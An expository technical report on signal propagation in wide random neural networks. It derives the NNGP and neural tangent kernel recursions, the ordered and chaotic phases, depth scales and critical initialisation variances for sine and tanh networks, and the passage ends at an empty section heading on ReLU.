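# Criticality in infinitely wide neural networks: the NNGP kernel, the neural tangent kernel and trainability at depth

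## Wide random networks and their two kernels

Criticality is a condition on the random numbers with which a neural network begins training. The network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and biases and changes them by gradient descent, in small steps that each follow the direction that most reduces the error on a set of examples. The typical size of the initial values strongly affects whether a very deep network can learn in a reasonable time. At the critical sizes, information about the input persists through far more layers than at other sizes. The theory finds these sizes by letting the layers grow infinitely wide, so that two functions of pairs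 of inputs describe the network. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel measures how similar two inputs remain after passing through the random layers, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) governs how training changes the output.

A network of a hundred layers may make no progress from the first training step on, although a five-layer network set up in the same way trains without trouble. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) describes how a poor initialisation causes this failure by making signals and gradients either fade as they pass through the layers or grow until they become unstable. If every layer shrinks the difference between two inputs by a tenth, about 0.003 per cent of it remains after 100 layers; if every layer enlarges it by a tenth, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The Xavier and Kaiming initialisations, which are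 still widely used, set the weight variance to avoid both outcomes. Working out exactly which variances do so, and what happens near them, requires a description of the random network that is simple enough to follow from layer to layer.

### Why wide layers become Gaussian

Take a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. It has L layers, N neurons in each hidden layer and an activation function φ, for example tanh or the rectifier ReLU, φ(u) = max(u, 0). For an input x with d coordinates, the pre-activation of neuron i in the first layer is

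z_i^(1)(x) = (σ_w/√d) Σ_k ω_ik x_k + σ_b β_i,

and every later layer acts on the activations of the layer below:

z_i^(ℓ+1)(x) = (σ_w/√N) Σ_j ω_ij φ(z_j^(ℓ)(x)) + σ_b β_i.

Each layer has its own ω and β, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. A weight therefore has variance σ_w²/N and a bias has variance σ_b². The factor 1/√N keeps the size of the sum stable as N grows, since a sum of N independent terms with mean zero typically has size proportional to √N. The output f(x) is the pre-activation of the last layer.

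First-layer pre-activations are exactly Gaussian at any width because they are linear combinations of Gaussian weights. A second-layer pre-activation is a scaled sum of N independent and identically distributed terms ω_ij φ(z_j^(1)(x)), so it approaches a Gaussian as N grows, by the central limit theorem. By the multivariate version of the theorem, its values at several inputs, z_i^(2)(x), z_i^(2)(x′) and so on, become jointly Gaussian. They are generally correlated because the same weights act on every input. A random function whose values at every finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal proved this limit for networks with one hidden layer in 1994 and suggested that something similar might hold for deeper ones.

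Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to any number of layers. Two neurons in the second layer receive the same activations but have independent weights, so their covariance is zero, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. The third layer then receives independent inputs, and the central limit theorem applies again. At finite N, however, the second layer is only approximately Gaussian and its neurons are only approximately independent. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time. In a real network all the layers have finite width at once, and the rate at which one layer approaches its limit might in principle affect the next.

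*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) closed this gap with a proof for hidden layers that grow simultaneously, even at different rates. The proof requires φ to be continuous and to grow no faster than linearly, |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u|, which holds for all the activation functions in common use. Some such condition is necessary, because there is no Gaussian limit if φ turns a Gaussian variable into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean or variance.

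### The NNGP kernel, with one layer by hand

A Gaussian process with mean zero has only its covariance left to specify. Multiply the expressions for z_i^(ℓ+1)(x) and z_i^(ℓ+1)(x′) and average over the random draws. Products of two different weights average to zero, the N products of a weight with itself each contribute the same amount, and the bias adds its variance. The result is the recursion

K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²,

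where u and v are Gaussian with mean zero, variances K^(ℓ)(x, x) and K^(ℓ)(x′, x′), and covariance K^(ℓ)(x, x′). The first layer supplies the starting point, K^(1)(x, x′) = σ_w² x·x′/d + σ_b². Only three numbers per pair of inputs pass from one layer to the next, and nothing random is left in the calculation.

For ReLU the expectation has a closed form. If θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation of u and v, and both have variance K, then

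E[φ(u)φ(v)] = (K/2π) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

Suppose a ReLU network has σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, and its two inputs have squared length d and lie at an angle of 60 degrees. In the first layer, each input has variance 2, and their covariance is 2 × ½ = 1. For a single input, θ = 0 and the expectation is K/2 = 1, so the variance in the second layer is again 2. For the pair, θ = π/3 and the bracket equals 0.866 + 1.047 = 1.913, so the covariance in the second layer is 2 × (2/2π) × 1.913 = 1.218. The correlation has risen from 0.5 to 0.609, so one random ReLU layer has made the two inputs more alike without changing the size of either signal.

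The kernel can also make predictions without any gradient descent. In Bayesian terms, the random network is a prior, a distribution over functions held before any data arrive. One then conditions on the training labels, which amounts to keeping the random functions that pass through them and discarding the rest. Write X for the m training inputs, y for their labels and K(X, X) for the m × m matrix of kernel values. The functions that remain have, at a new input x,

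mean K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y and variance K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x).

If the labels are noisy, the noise variance is added to the diagonal of K(X, X). In the example, suppose the network has one hidden layer and the only training label is a noiseless 1 at the first input. The Bayesian prediction at the second input then has mean 1.218/2 = 0.609, up from 0, and variance 2 − 1.218²/2 ≈ 1.26, down from 2.

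Matthews and colleagues tested how closely networks of ordinary size match the Gaussian process. They compared its predictions with samples from the true Bayesian posterior of networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The two agreed closely on five of six small data sets. On the sixth, which concerns the resistance of yacht hulls, the finite network predicted better. In one comparison, sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

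### The neural tangent kernel

Most networks learn by gradient descent, and the Bayesian formula does not describe that. Suppose that training minimises the squared error ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² with learning rate η, in steps small enough to treat time as continuous. Every parameter θ_a then changes at the rate −η Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∂f(x_i)/∂θ_a. By the chain rule the output at any input x changes at the rate

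df(x)/dt = −η Σ_i Θ̂(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), with Θ̂(x, x′) = Σ_a (∂f(x)/∂θ_a)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_a).

The function Θ̂ is the neural tangent kernel, introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It is large when the same parameters affect the outputs at x and x′, so correcting an error at x′ also changes the output at x. The equation is exact at any width, but at finite width Θ̂ depends on the random draw and changes during training, so it is of limited use there by itself.

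At infinite width it has a recursion of its own. Consider the gradient of a pre-activation in layer ℓ+1 and split the parameters into those of that layer and those below. The derivative with respect to ω_ij is σ_w φ(z_j^(ℓ)(x))/√N, and the derivative with respect to β_i is σ_b. Multiplying the derivatives at x and x′ and summing gives

(σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ(z_j^(ℓ)(x)) φ(z_j^(ℓ)(x′)) + σ_b²,

which tends to K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) by the law of large numbers. A parameter further down acts through the neurons of layer ℓ, and its derivative is Σ_j (σ_w/√N) ω_ij φ′(z_j^(ℓ)(x)) times the derivative of z_j^(ℓ)(x). In the product at two inputs, the terms that pair different neurons vanish in the limit. The terms that pair a neuron with itself each contain the tangent kernel of layer ℓ. Together,

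Θ^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) + σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] Θ^(ℓ)(x, x′), with Θ^(1) = K^(1).

Jacot and colleagues interpret the first term as the top layer's contribution to learning and the second as the contribution of all lower layers, multiplied by a factor that accounts for their gradients passing through one more layer. If training changes only the top layer, the second term drops out and the tangent kernel equals the NNGP kernel.

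For ReLU, φ′ is 1 for a positive argument and 0 for a negative one, so E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] is the probability that both pre-activations are positive. In the example, where σ_w² = 2, this probability is ½ for a single input, so the factor σ_w² E[φ′²] is 1. For two inputs at 60 degrees, the probability is ⅓ and the factor is ⅔. Θ^(2) is therefore 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 for an input with itself and 1.218 + ⅔ × 1 = 1.885 for the pair. These factors multiply over many layers, so a value slightly above or below 1 eventually dominates everything else. For nearby inputs, once the signal has settled, the factor is χ₁, the growth factor that distinguishes ordered from chaotic networks.

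### Parameterisation and the counting of biases

Published formulas for the NTK differ because gradients depend on which variables are treated as the parameters. This report uses the NTK parameterisation, which trains the standard normal variables ω and β. Ordinary software uses the standard parameterisation, which draws the weights with variance σ_w²/N and trains them directly. Both describe the same random functions and have the same NNGP kernel, but in the standard parameterisation the derivative with respect to a weight is larger by a factor of √N/σ_w. The tangent kernel therefore grows in proportion to the width, and the largest stable learning rate shrinks as 1/N.

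Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020), in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*, tabulate how the parameterisation affects the tangent kernel. In the NTK parameterisation, a layer's biases add σ_b² to the kernel. In their improved standard parameterisation, which has a finite limit, the biases add 1, and the weights' contribution is multiplied by the width of the original finite network. The difference matters most at σ_b = 0, where biases in the NTK parameterisation stay at zero, while ordinary biases start at zero but change during training. Combette and colleagues use another parameterisation, which keeps the factor 1/√N in front of the weights but puts σ_w and σ_b into the initial variances, so a layer's own parameters contribute E[φ(u)φ(v)] + 1 instead of K^(ℓ+1).

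The choice of parameterisation does not affect the critical variances, which depend only on the NNGP recursion, but it changes constants in the NTK and the relative speed at which weights and biases learn. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues found that kernels from the two parameterisations reached very similar errors on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It is therefore reasonable to use the simpler formula, as long as one does not compare absolute learning rates across papers.

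### A kernel that stays fixed during training

Jacot and colleagues proved two results about the NTK of a network of fixed depth. First, as the widths go to infinity, Θ̂ at initialisation converges to the deterministic kernel Θ of the recursion, so networks with different random initialisations have the same kernel in the limit. Second, in this limit the kernel stays equal to Θ during training, over any time interval on which the accumulated training signal remains bounded. The second result assumes that φ has a bounded second derivative. This excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero, though they expected that only their proof needed the assumption.

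*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives rates as N, the width shared by all hidden layers, grows. If the loss is squared error, the learning rate is small enough and Θ has no zero eigenvalues on the training set, then throughout training the kernel changes by at most order 1/√N, and the network differs from its linear approximation by at most the same order. This approximation is the first-order Taylor expansion of the output in the parameters around their initial values. It is accurate because each weight in a wide network hardly moves, while the many small movements add up to a finite change in the output.

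The kernel changed somewhat less in their experiments than the bound allows. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps, the change was closer to 1/N. The initial kernel of a single finite network differs from the infinite-width one by about 1/√N, so at large width the random spread between networks is a bigger source of error than the drift during training. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019), who wrote the *Neural Tangents* software library for such calculations, trained a hundred networks of width 2,048 on noisy points from a sine curve. The mean and spread of the networks' predictions agreed closely with the infinite-width formula. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation grows with the size of the training set and falls with width, so such agreement is easier to get with little data.

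### Learning speeds, condition number and mean predictor

With a constant kernel, training under squared error is a linear problem. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the vector of training errors by the matrix 1 − ηΘ(X, X). Along an eigenvector of Θ(X, X) with eigenvalue λ, the error after t steps is therefore (1 − ηλ)^t times its initial value, which is approximately e^(−ηλt) for small steps.

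Let the training set consist of the two inputs of the example and the network have one hidden layer. The kernel matrix has 4 on the diagonal and 1.885 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues

λ_max = 4 + 1.885 = 5.885 and λ_min = 4 − 1.885 = 2.115.

The first eigenvalue sets how fast training changes the average of the two outputs, and the second sets how fast it changes their difference. The average changes quickly because the corrections to the two outputs reinforce each other. The difference changes slowly because the corrections partly cancel. If the labels are 1 and −1, the network only has to learn the difference, so all of its learning is slow. If the inputs were more similar, the off-diagonal entry would be closer to 4 and the slow eigenvalue would approach zero.

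The learning rate cannot simply be raised to compensate, because an error shrinks only if |1 − ηλ| < 1, that is, if η < 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue sets the strictest limit, here 2/5.885 ≈ 0.34. At η = 0.4 the error in the average would change sign at every step and grow by 35 per cent each time. The theorem of Lee, Xiao and colleagues uses the slightly smaller threshold 2/(λ_min + λ_max), which is 0.25 here and nearly equals 2/λ_max when one eigenvalue dominates. There is no rigorous bound of this sort for networks of finite width, but Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found in experiments that the largest usable rate scales as 2/λ_max.

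Training time depends on the condition number κ = λ_max/λ_min. If η = 1/λ_max, half the limit, the fast error vanishes in one step and the slow error is multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at each step. In the example, κ is 2.78, and 16 steps reduce the slow error a thousandfold. With κ = 1,000, the same reduction takes about 6,900 steps. In general, the number of steps is roughly proportional to κ, so a network whose condition number grows exponentially with depth is untrainable in practice. Xiao and colleagues therefore use κ to measure trainability. In deep networks the NTK typically has one large eigenvalue, well separated from a cluster of smaller ones, so they divide the largest eigenvalue by a typical one from the cluster.

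Low training error says nothing about new inputs. For those, let training run until the training errors are zero and average over random initialisations. The initial output has mean zero and drops out, and the predictions on a set of test inputs are P(Θ) y, where

P(Θ) = Θ(test, train) Θ(train, train)⁻¹

is the mean predictor. It has the same form as the Bayesian mean with Θ in place of K, and the answers differ. Given the single label 1 at the first input, gradient descent predicts 1.885/4 ≈ 0.47 at the second, against 0.61 from the Bayesian formula. Xiao and colleagues use the mean predictor to judge generalisation. If depth erases the dependence of Θ on the inputs and every entry of P(Θ) becomes the same, then labels centred on zero produce the prediction zero everywhere, however well the network fits its training set.

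### Width first, then depth

Both recursions hold for a fixed number of layers as N goes to infinity. Conclusions about very deep networks come from a second limit, in which ℓ grows. Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, notes that the edge-of-chaos theory takes width to infinity before depth and that other orders give different results. If width and depth grow together at a fixed ratio, the NTK of a fully connected network remains random even in the limit, so the constant-kernel description fails when depth is comparable to width.

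Matthews and colleagues measured the beginning of this effect in random ReLU networks. They compared the outputs of 2,000 networks at ten inputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting Gaussian process. For every depth, the discrepancy fell as the layers widened, but at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. Combette and colleagues identify the ratio of depth to width, L/N, as the quantity that controls such corrections. By this measure, a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons is a hundred times closer to the limit than one with 100 layers of 100 neurons.

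## The ordered phase, the chaotic phase and the boundary between them

The NNGP recursion computes each layer's kernel by applying the same formula to the previous layer's kernel. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) treated this recursion as a dynamical system, with depth as time, and worked out what the kernel values converge to. For tanh networks, they found two kinds of limiting behavior, separated by a line in the plane of weight and bias variances.

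### One input and its steady signal

A single input can be followed on its own, because its variance q^(ℓ) = K^(ℓ)(x, x) evolves without reference to any other input:

q^(ℓ+1) = σ_w² E[φ(u)²] + σ_b², with u Gaussian of mean zero and variance q^(ℓ).

In a wide layer, q^(ℓ) is also the squared length of the pre-activation vector divided by N, so Poole and colleagues call this the length map. If φ is bounded, the map's output is bounded too, so very large signals shrink. A positive bias variance keeps small signals from shrinking to zero. Between these extremes, the map has a fixed point, which is the steady signal q*.

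For the sine activation, φ(u) = sin u, the Gaussian average has a closed form and a pocket calculator is enough:

q^(ℓ+1) = σ_w² (1 − e^(−2q^(ℓ)))/2 + σ_b².

With σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.1, an input that starts with variance q = 2 falls to 0.591 after one layer, 0.447 after two, 0.395 after three and 0.358 after six. An input that starts at q = 0.1 rises to 0.191, 0.259 and 0.302 over the first three layers and reaches 0.347 after six. Both approach q* ≈ 0.353, and the ratio between their variances falls from 20 to 1.03 over the six layers.

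Each layer multiplies a small deviation from q* by the slope of the map at q*. This slope is σ_w² (E[φ′(u)²] + E[φ(u)φ″(u)]), which for sine is σ_w² e^(−2q*), or 0.493 in the example. In the tanh networks of Poole and colleagues, the signal often came close to q* within four layers, and simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted curve.

Earlier work mostly assumed that the signal has only one steady value, q*. Combette and colleagues (2026) proved that for a class of bounded activation functions that includes sine and tanh, every nonzero input ends at the same q*. This can fail for unbounded activations such as ReLU, whose length map, q^(ℓ+1) = σ_w² q^(ℓ)/2 + σ_b², has no finite steady value once σ_w² exceeds 2.

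### Two inputs and the growth factor χ₁

Since lengths settle so quickly, Poole and colleagues set the variances of both inputs to q* and followed only their correlation c. Dividing the covariance recursion by q* gives the correlation map

M(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²)/q*,

where u and v have variance q* and correlation c. If c = 1, then u and v are the same variable, the numerator is the length map at its fixed point, and M(1) = q*/q* = 1. So c = 1 is a fixed point for every choice of variances, as it has to be, since two identical inputs remain identical however many layers they pass through. The variances only decide whether correlations slightly below 1 move towards it or away from it.

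That depends on the slope of M at 1. To find it, write u = √q* ζ₁ and v = √q* (c ζ₁ + √(1−c²) ζ₂), where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are independent standard normal variables, and differentiate E[φ(u)φ(v)] with respect to c. The derivative is

√q* E[φ(u) φ′(v) (ζ₁ − c ζ₂/√(1−c²))].

A standard normal ζ satisfies E[ζ f(ζ)] = E[f′(ζ)], by integration by parts. Applied to the ζ₁ term, this gives q* E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] + c q* E[φ(u)φ″(v)]. Applied to the ζ₂ term, it gives −c q* E[φ(u)φ″(v)], which cancels the unwanted part. Hence

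M′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)], and at c = 1, χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(u)²].

χ₁ is also the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs. Suppose the inputs have pre-activations z_j and z_j + δ_j at neuron j. Their activations differ by about φ′(z_j)δ_j. The next layer's biases are the same for both inputs and cancel in the difference, while its weights add up N of these small terms with random signs. The mean squared difference in the next layer is σ_w² times the average of φ′(z_j)² δ_j². When the inputs are close, δ_j is almost independent of z_j, so this average is approximately the product of the averages of φ′(z_j)² and δ_j². The first of these, multiplied by σ_w², is χ₁. The squared distance per neuron is 2q*(1 − c), which is why the two calculations agree. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, works with the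 logarithm of this squared distance. At infinite width, each layer adds the constant ln χ₁ to it, as long as the distance is small.

The slope of M at c = 1 also determines what happens to inputs that are far apart, because M is convex between 0 and 1. Its second derivative is σ_w² q* E[φ″(u)φ″(v)]. When c is not negative, u and v each consist of a shared Gaussian part and a private part. Given the shared part, they are independent and have the same distribution, so the expectation is an average of squares and cannot be negative. The same argument shows that M(0) is at least 0. If the slope at c = 1 is at most 1, M lies above the diagonal between 0 and 1, and each layer raises the correlation. If the slope is greater than 1, M is below the diagonal just before c = 1. Since M starts at or above 0, it must cross the diagonal exactly once, at some c* < 1.

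### The phase diagram

An initialisation with χ₁ < 1 is in the ordered phase, where every pair of inputs becomes more alike with depth and their correlation converges to c* = 1. An initialisation with χ₁ > 1 is in the chaotic phase, where the fixed point at 1 is unstable, nearby inputs separate, and the correlation of every pair converges to the same c* < 1. The initialisations with χ₁ = 1 form the critical line, or edge of chaos.

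Poole and colleagues studied how c* changes in a tanh network as σ_w rises with σ_b held fixed. At small σ_w the biases dominate. They add the same random numbers to the pre-activations of every input, which makes all inputs look alike, so c* = 1. Once χ₁ has passed 1, the weights and the nonlinearity decorrelate inputs about as strongly as the biases correlate them, and c* takes an intermediate value that falls as σ_w rises. At large σ_w the weights dominate and c* approaches 0, so any two inputs become nearly orthogonal.

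The edge of the diagram where σ_b = 0 and the weights are small enough (σ_w < 1 for tanh or sine) is an exception, because the steady signal there is itself zero. Distances between inputs shrink as in the ordered phase, but the variances shrink at the same rate. Combette and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that the correlation, which depends on their ratio, can therefore settle at a value that still depends on the pair of inputs. They class this segment as a separate "vanishing variance" phase. It is of little practical use, because the distances and variances both become numerically indistinguishable from zero within a few layers.

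### A sine network at three settings

The integrals for sine networks can all be done by hand. Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, give the steady signal as

q* = σ_b² + σ_w²/2 + ½ W(−σ_w² e^(−σ_w² − 2σ_b²)),

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w ↦ w e^w. The growth factor is χ₁ = σ_w² (1 + e^(−2q*))/2. Setting it to 1 and eliminating q* gives the critical line,

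σ_b² = 1 − σ_w² − ½ ln(2/σ_w² − 1), for σ_w² from 1 up to 2.

A sine network is never chaotic when σ_w² is below 1 and always chaotic when σ_w² is 2 or more. Between these values, raising the bias variance σ_b² moves the network from the chaotic phase to the ordered phase. It increases the fixed-point variance of the pre-activations, so more of them fall near the crests and troughs of the sine, where its slope is small. At σ_w² = 1.5, the transition occurs at σ_b² ≈ 0.049.

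Choosing a steady signal q* and solving for the variances is often easier. With q* = 0.5, the condition χ₁ = 1 gives σ_w² = 2/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1.462, and the length map then gives σ_b² = 0.5 − 0.462 = 0.038. The table compares this critical setting with an ordered and a chaotic one. It tracks the correlation between two inputs, starting at 0.9 with both signals already at q*, using the correlation map for sine, M(c) = (σ_w² e^(−q*) sinh(q* c) + σ_b²)/q*.

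| Setting (σ_w², σ_b²) | Phase | q* | χ₁ | c* | c after 1 layer | after 10 layers | after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | ordered | 0.353 | 0.747 | 1 | 0.926 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| (1.462, 0.038) | critical | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.936 |
| (2, 0) | chaotic | 0.797 | 1.203 | 0 | 0.883 | 0.619 | 0.013 |

After one layer, the three networks hardly differ. After fifty layers, the ordered network has merged the two inputs, the chaotic network has made them nearly orthogonal, and the critical network has changed their correlation by less than 0.04.

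A second pair, starting at correlation 0.5, shows how well each network still distinguishes between different input pairs. At layer 50 its correlation is 0.865 in the critical network, against 0.936 for the first pair. In the chaotic network the two values are 0.003 and 0.013, and in the ordered network they differ by less than one part in a million. Even in the critical network the gap between the pairs has shrunk from 0.4 to about 0.07, since correlations on the critical line still converge to 1, though much more slowly than exponentially.

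SIRENs, which are networks of sine layers that store an image or a sound as a function of its coordinates, use the chaotic setting. Their original initialisation draws weights with variance 2/N and biases whose variance vanishes as the network widens, so at infinite width σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0. PyTorch's default initialisation gives the same network σ_w² = 1/3 and a very small bias variance, so each layer reduces squared distances to about a third.

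Combette and colleagues computed the output frequencies of untrained sine networks with 4 to 32 layers. With depth, the spectrum broadened well past the frequency set by the first layer under the SIREN initialisation and collapsed under the PyTorch default. To test the formulas, they also measured the spread of pre-activations and of layer-to-layer derivatives over a grid of weight and bias settings. The measured contours matched the predicted ones, even though the networks were only 256 neurons wide and ten layers deep.

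### Why "chaos", and what it makes possible

In physics a system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. In a network with χ₁ > 1, small differences between inputs grow this way from layer to layer. At the setting (2, 0), two inputs with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁶ have a correlation of 0.9 after a little over 60 layers. The logarithm of χ₁ corresponds to the Lyapunov exponent in dynamical systems theory, which is positive for chaotic systems. The analogy is imperfect because a network has finitely many layers, which is why Poole and colleagues speak of transient chaos.

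They were interested in chaos as a source of expressivity, the ability of a network to compute complicated functions. To measure it they sent a circle of inputs through a random network and followed its shape. Merely enlarging a circle makes it longer and flatter by the same factor, so a traveller going round it still turns through 360 degrees. A nonlinear layer also puts in new bends. Let g be the squared speed at which the image of the circle is traced out and k its curvature, both scaled so that they do not depend on the width. Then

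g^(ℓ+1) = χ₁ g^(ℓ) and (k^(ℓ+1))² = (k^(ℓ))²/χ₁ + 3χ₂/χ₁², with χ₂ = σ_w² E[φ″(u)²].

Stretching divides the squared curvature by χ₁, and the second term adds to it. Multiplying the two equations gives the squared rate of turning, g k², which increases at each layer by 3(χ₂/χ₁) g^(ℓ). In the chaotic phase g grows exponentially and the rate of turning grows with it, whereas in the ordered phase g decays to zero and the rate of turning stops increasing.

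By these formulas, the sine network at (2, 0) makes the circle about a hundred times longer after 50 layers. The circle's curvature levels off at just under three times its starting value, and the direction of travel along it rotates by the equivalent of about 280 full turns. At the ordered setting (1, 0.1), the circle shrinks to less than a thousandth of its original length, and the total rotation never exceeds about 1.6 turns. Poole and colleagues confirmed the recursions in simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. They also traced a flat decision boundary from the last layer back to the input, where some of its curvatures grew exponentially with depth.

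Width is a poor substitute for depth. Poole and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and a bounded activation function that never decreases, such as tanh, can lengthen a curve at most in proportion to the square root of its width, whatever its weights. In an experiment, widening such a network to 10,000 neurons did not help it reproduce rapidly varying functions that deep chaotic networks could reproduce. The theorem does not cover sine, which rises and falls.

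These results establish that deep random networks can compute functions that shallow ones cannot efficiently match, but not that gradient descent can make use of those functions. The sensitivity that produces them makes learning harder. In the chaotic phase, the network is sensitive to its weights as well as its inputs, so a small change to the weights of an early layer can alter the whole function it computes. Xiao and colleagues compare chaotic networks to hash functions, which are designed to send similar inputs to unrelated outputs.

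### How both phases lose information

The ordered phase merges inputs and the chaotic phase scatters them, but both remove the information a later layer needs to distinguish similar inputs from dissimilar ones. All inputs look identical if every pair has correlation 1, and equally different if every pair has correlation 0. In the second case, a photograph of a cat is as far from a photograph of another cat as from one of a lorry. In both phases, the kernel at large depth is a fixed matrix, with q* on the diagonal and c*q* everywhere else, whatever the data were.

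No difference vanishes completely after finitely many layers, but rounding and finite width limit how well a readout can recover it. After 100 layers at the table's ordered setting, the two pre-activation vectors differ by about two parts in ten million of their length, close to the resolution of single-precision arithmetic. In the chaotic network, a correlation of 0.013 remains at layer 50. Two unrelated random vectors with 1,000 coordinates typically have a correlation of about 0.03 in magnitude, so at that width the remaining correlation is too small to distinguish from chance.

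Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this loss into a number of layers. They expanded both maps around their fixed points and found that the distance to the limit decays as e^(−ℓ/ξ), with one depth scale for the length of a single input and another for the correlation of a pair:

1/ξ_q = −ln(χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ″(u)]) and 1/ξ = −ln(σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]), with u and v at correlation c*.

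The second logarithm contains the slope of the correlation map at c*. In the ordered phase, c* = 1 and the slope is χ₁. (The last line of their derivation for this case has −χ₁, which is a sign error.) In the chaotic phase, the slope at c* is below 1 because M crosses the diagonal there from above. Nearby inputs first separate at the rate χ₁, and the correlation of every pair then converges to c* at the slower rate set by this slope. At (2, 0) the slope is σ_w² e^(−q*) = 0.902. The depth scale is therefore 3.4 layers for the ordered sine network and 9.6 for the chaotic one, while ξ_q is between 1 and 2 layers in all three settings.

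At the critical line the slope χ₁ reaches 1 and ξ becomes infinite. The depth scale for the length stays finite for tanh, because the term E[φ(u)φ″(u)] is negative and keeps the sum that sets this scale well below 1. A network at criticality therefore still loses information about an input's length within a few layers, but it preserves the angle between inputs for longer. Because the lengths converge so quickly, it is justified to fix both variances at q* before following the correlation, at least when q* is not close to zero.

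Schoenholz and colleagues checked the formulas by iterating the full recursions for tanh, with σ_w² from 0.1 to 3 and σ_b² from 0.01 to 0.3, and fitting exponentials to their convergence. The fitted depth scales agreed well with the predictions, and ξ diverged where χ₁ crossed 1. This tests only the linear approximation, because both the recursions and the predictions assume infinite width. The evidence that the maps describe actual networks comes from simulations such as those of Poole and colleagues, in which correlations took about 20 layers to approach their limit and lengths took about four.

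The depth scale ξ made it possible to apply the phase diagram to networks of finite depth. Poole and colleagues had classified initialisations by their behaviour at unlimited depth, where every network off the critical line loses its information. A network with L layers only needs ξ to be comparable to L. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed this as a necessary condition for training, and it is more plausible because χ₁ also multiplies the squared gradients at each layer of the backward pass. Close to the line, on either side, ξ is roughly 1/|χ₁ − 1|, so χ₁ must be within about 0.1 of 1 for ten layers and within about 0.001 for a thousand.

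## Critical weight and bias variances for common activation functions

The critical sine network of the previous section came from choosing the steady signal q* first and then solving for the variances. The same approach works for other activation functions. The condition χ₁ = 1 fixes the weight variance, and the length map at its fixed point fixes the bias variance:

σ_w² = 1/E[φ′(u)²] and σ_b² = q* − E[φ(u)²]/E[φ′(u)²], with u Gaussian of mean zero and variance q*.

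Each q* that makes the second expression non-negative gives one critical initialisation, and varying q* traces out the critical line. Caesar uses this recipe, as do Roberts and Yaida (2021) in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which is based on research with Boris Hanin. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) give an algorithm for a fixed bias variance in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*. It starts at q = 0, repeatedly replaces q by σ_b² + E[φ²]/E[φ′²] until q stops changing, and then computes σ_w² from the final q. They proved that a tanh network has a critical weight variance for every bias variance.

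### Sine and tanh

For sine, the ratio of E[φ²] to E[φ′²] is tanh q*, so the recipe reduces to

σ_w² = 1 + tanh q* and σ_b² = q* − tanh q*.

For tanh networks the averages have no closed form, but they are one-dimensional integrals that a computer evaluates at once.

| Steady signal q* | Sine (σ_w², σ_b²) | Tanh (σ_w², σ_b²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.1 | (1.100, 0.0003) | (1.178, 0.0008) |
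| 0.5 | (1.462, 0.038) | (1.688, 0.038) |
| 1 | (1.762, 0.238) | (2.153, 0.151) |

The critical lines for tanh and sine both start at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0) and at first stay close to the axis of zero bias variance. There, σ_b² is about (σ_w² − 1)³/3 for sine and half that for tanh, so at a weight variance of 1.1 the critical bias variance is well under 0.001. Further along, the lines separate because the critical weight variance stays below 2 for sine but keeps growing for tanh.

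Caesar's simulations of tanh networks use the critical point (1.95, 0.09), where q* is about 0.77. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (Bukva, de Gier and colleagues, 2023) singles out the nearby point (2.00, 0.104), where q* = π²/12 ≈ 0.82, because the outputs of the tanh neurons there spread as evenly as possible between −1 and 1. If q* is much smaller, the pre-activations stay in the range where tanh z ≈ z and the network is almost linear, while a much larger q* puts most neurons near ±1, where they behave like switches. The critical line therefore contains very different networks that share only the property of preserving small distances.

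### ReLU and leaky ReLU

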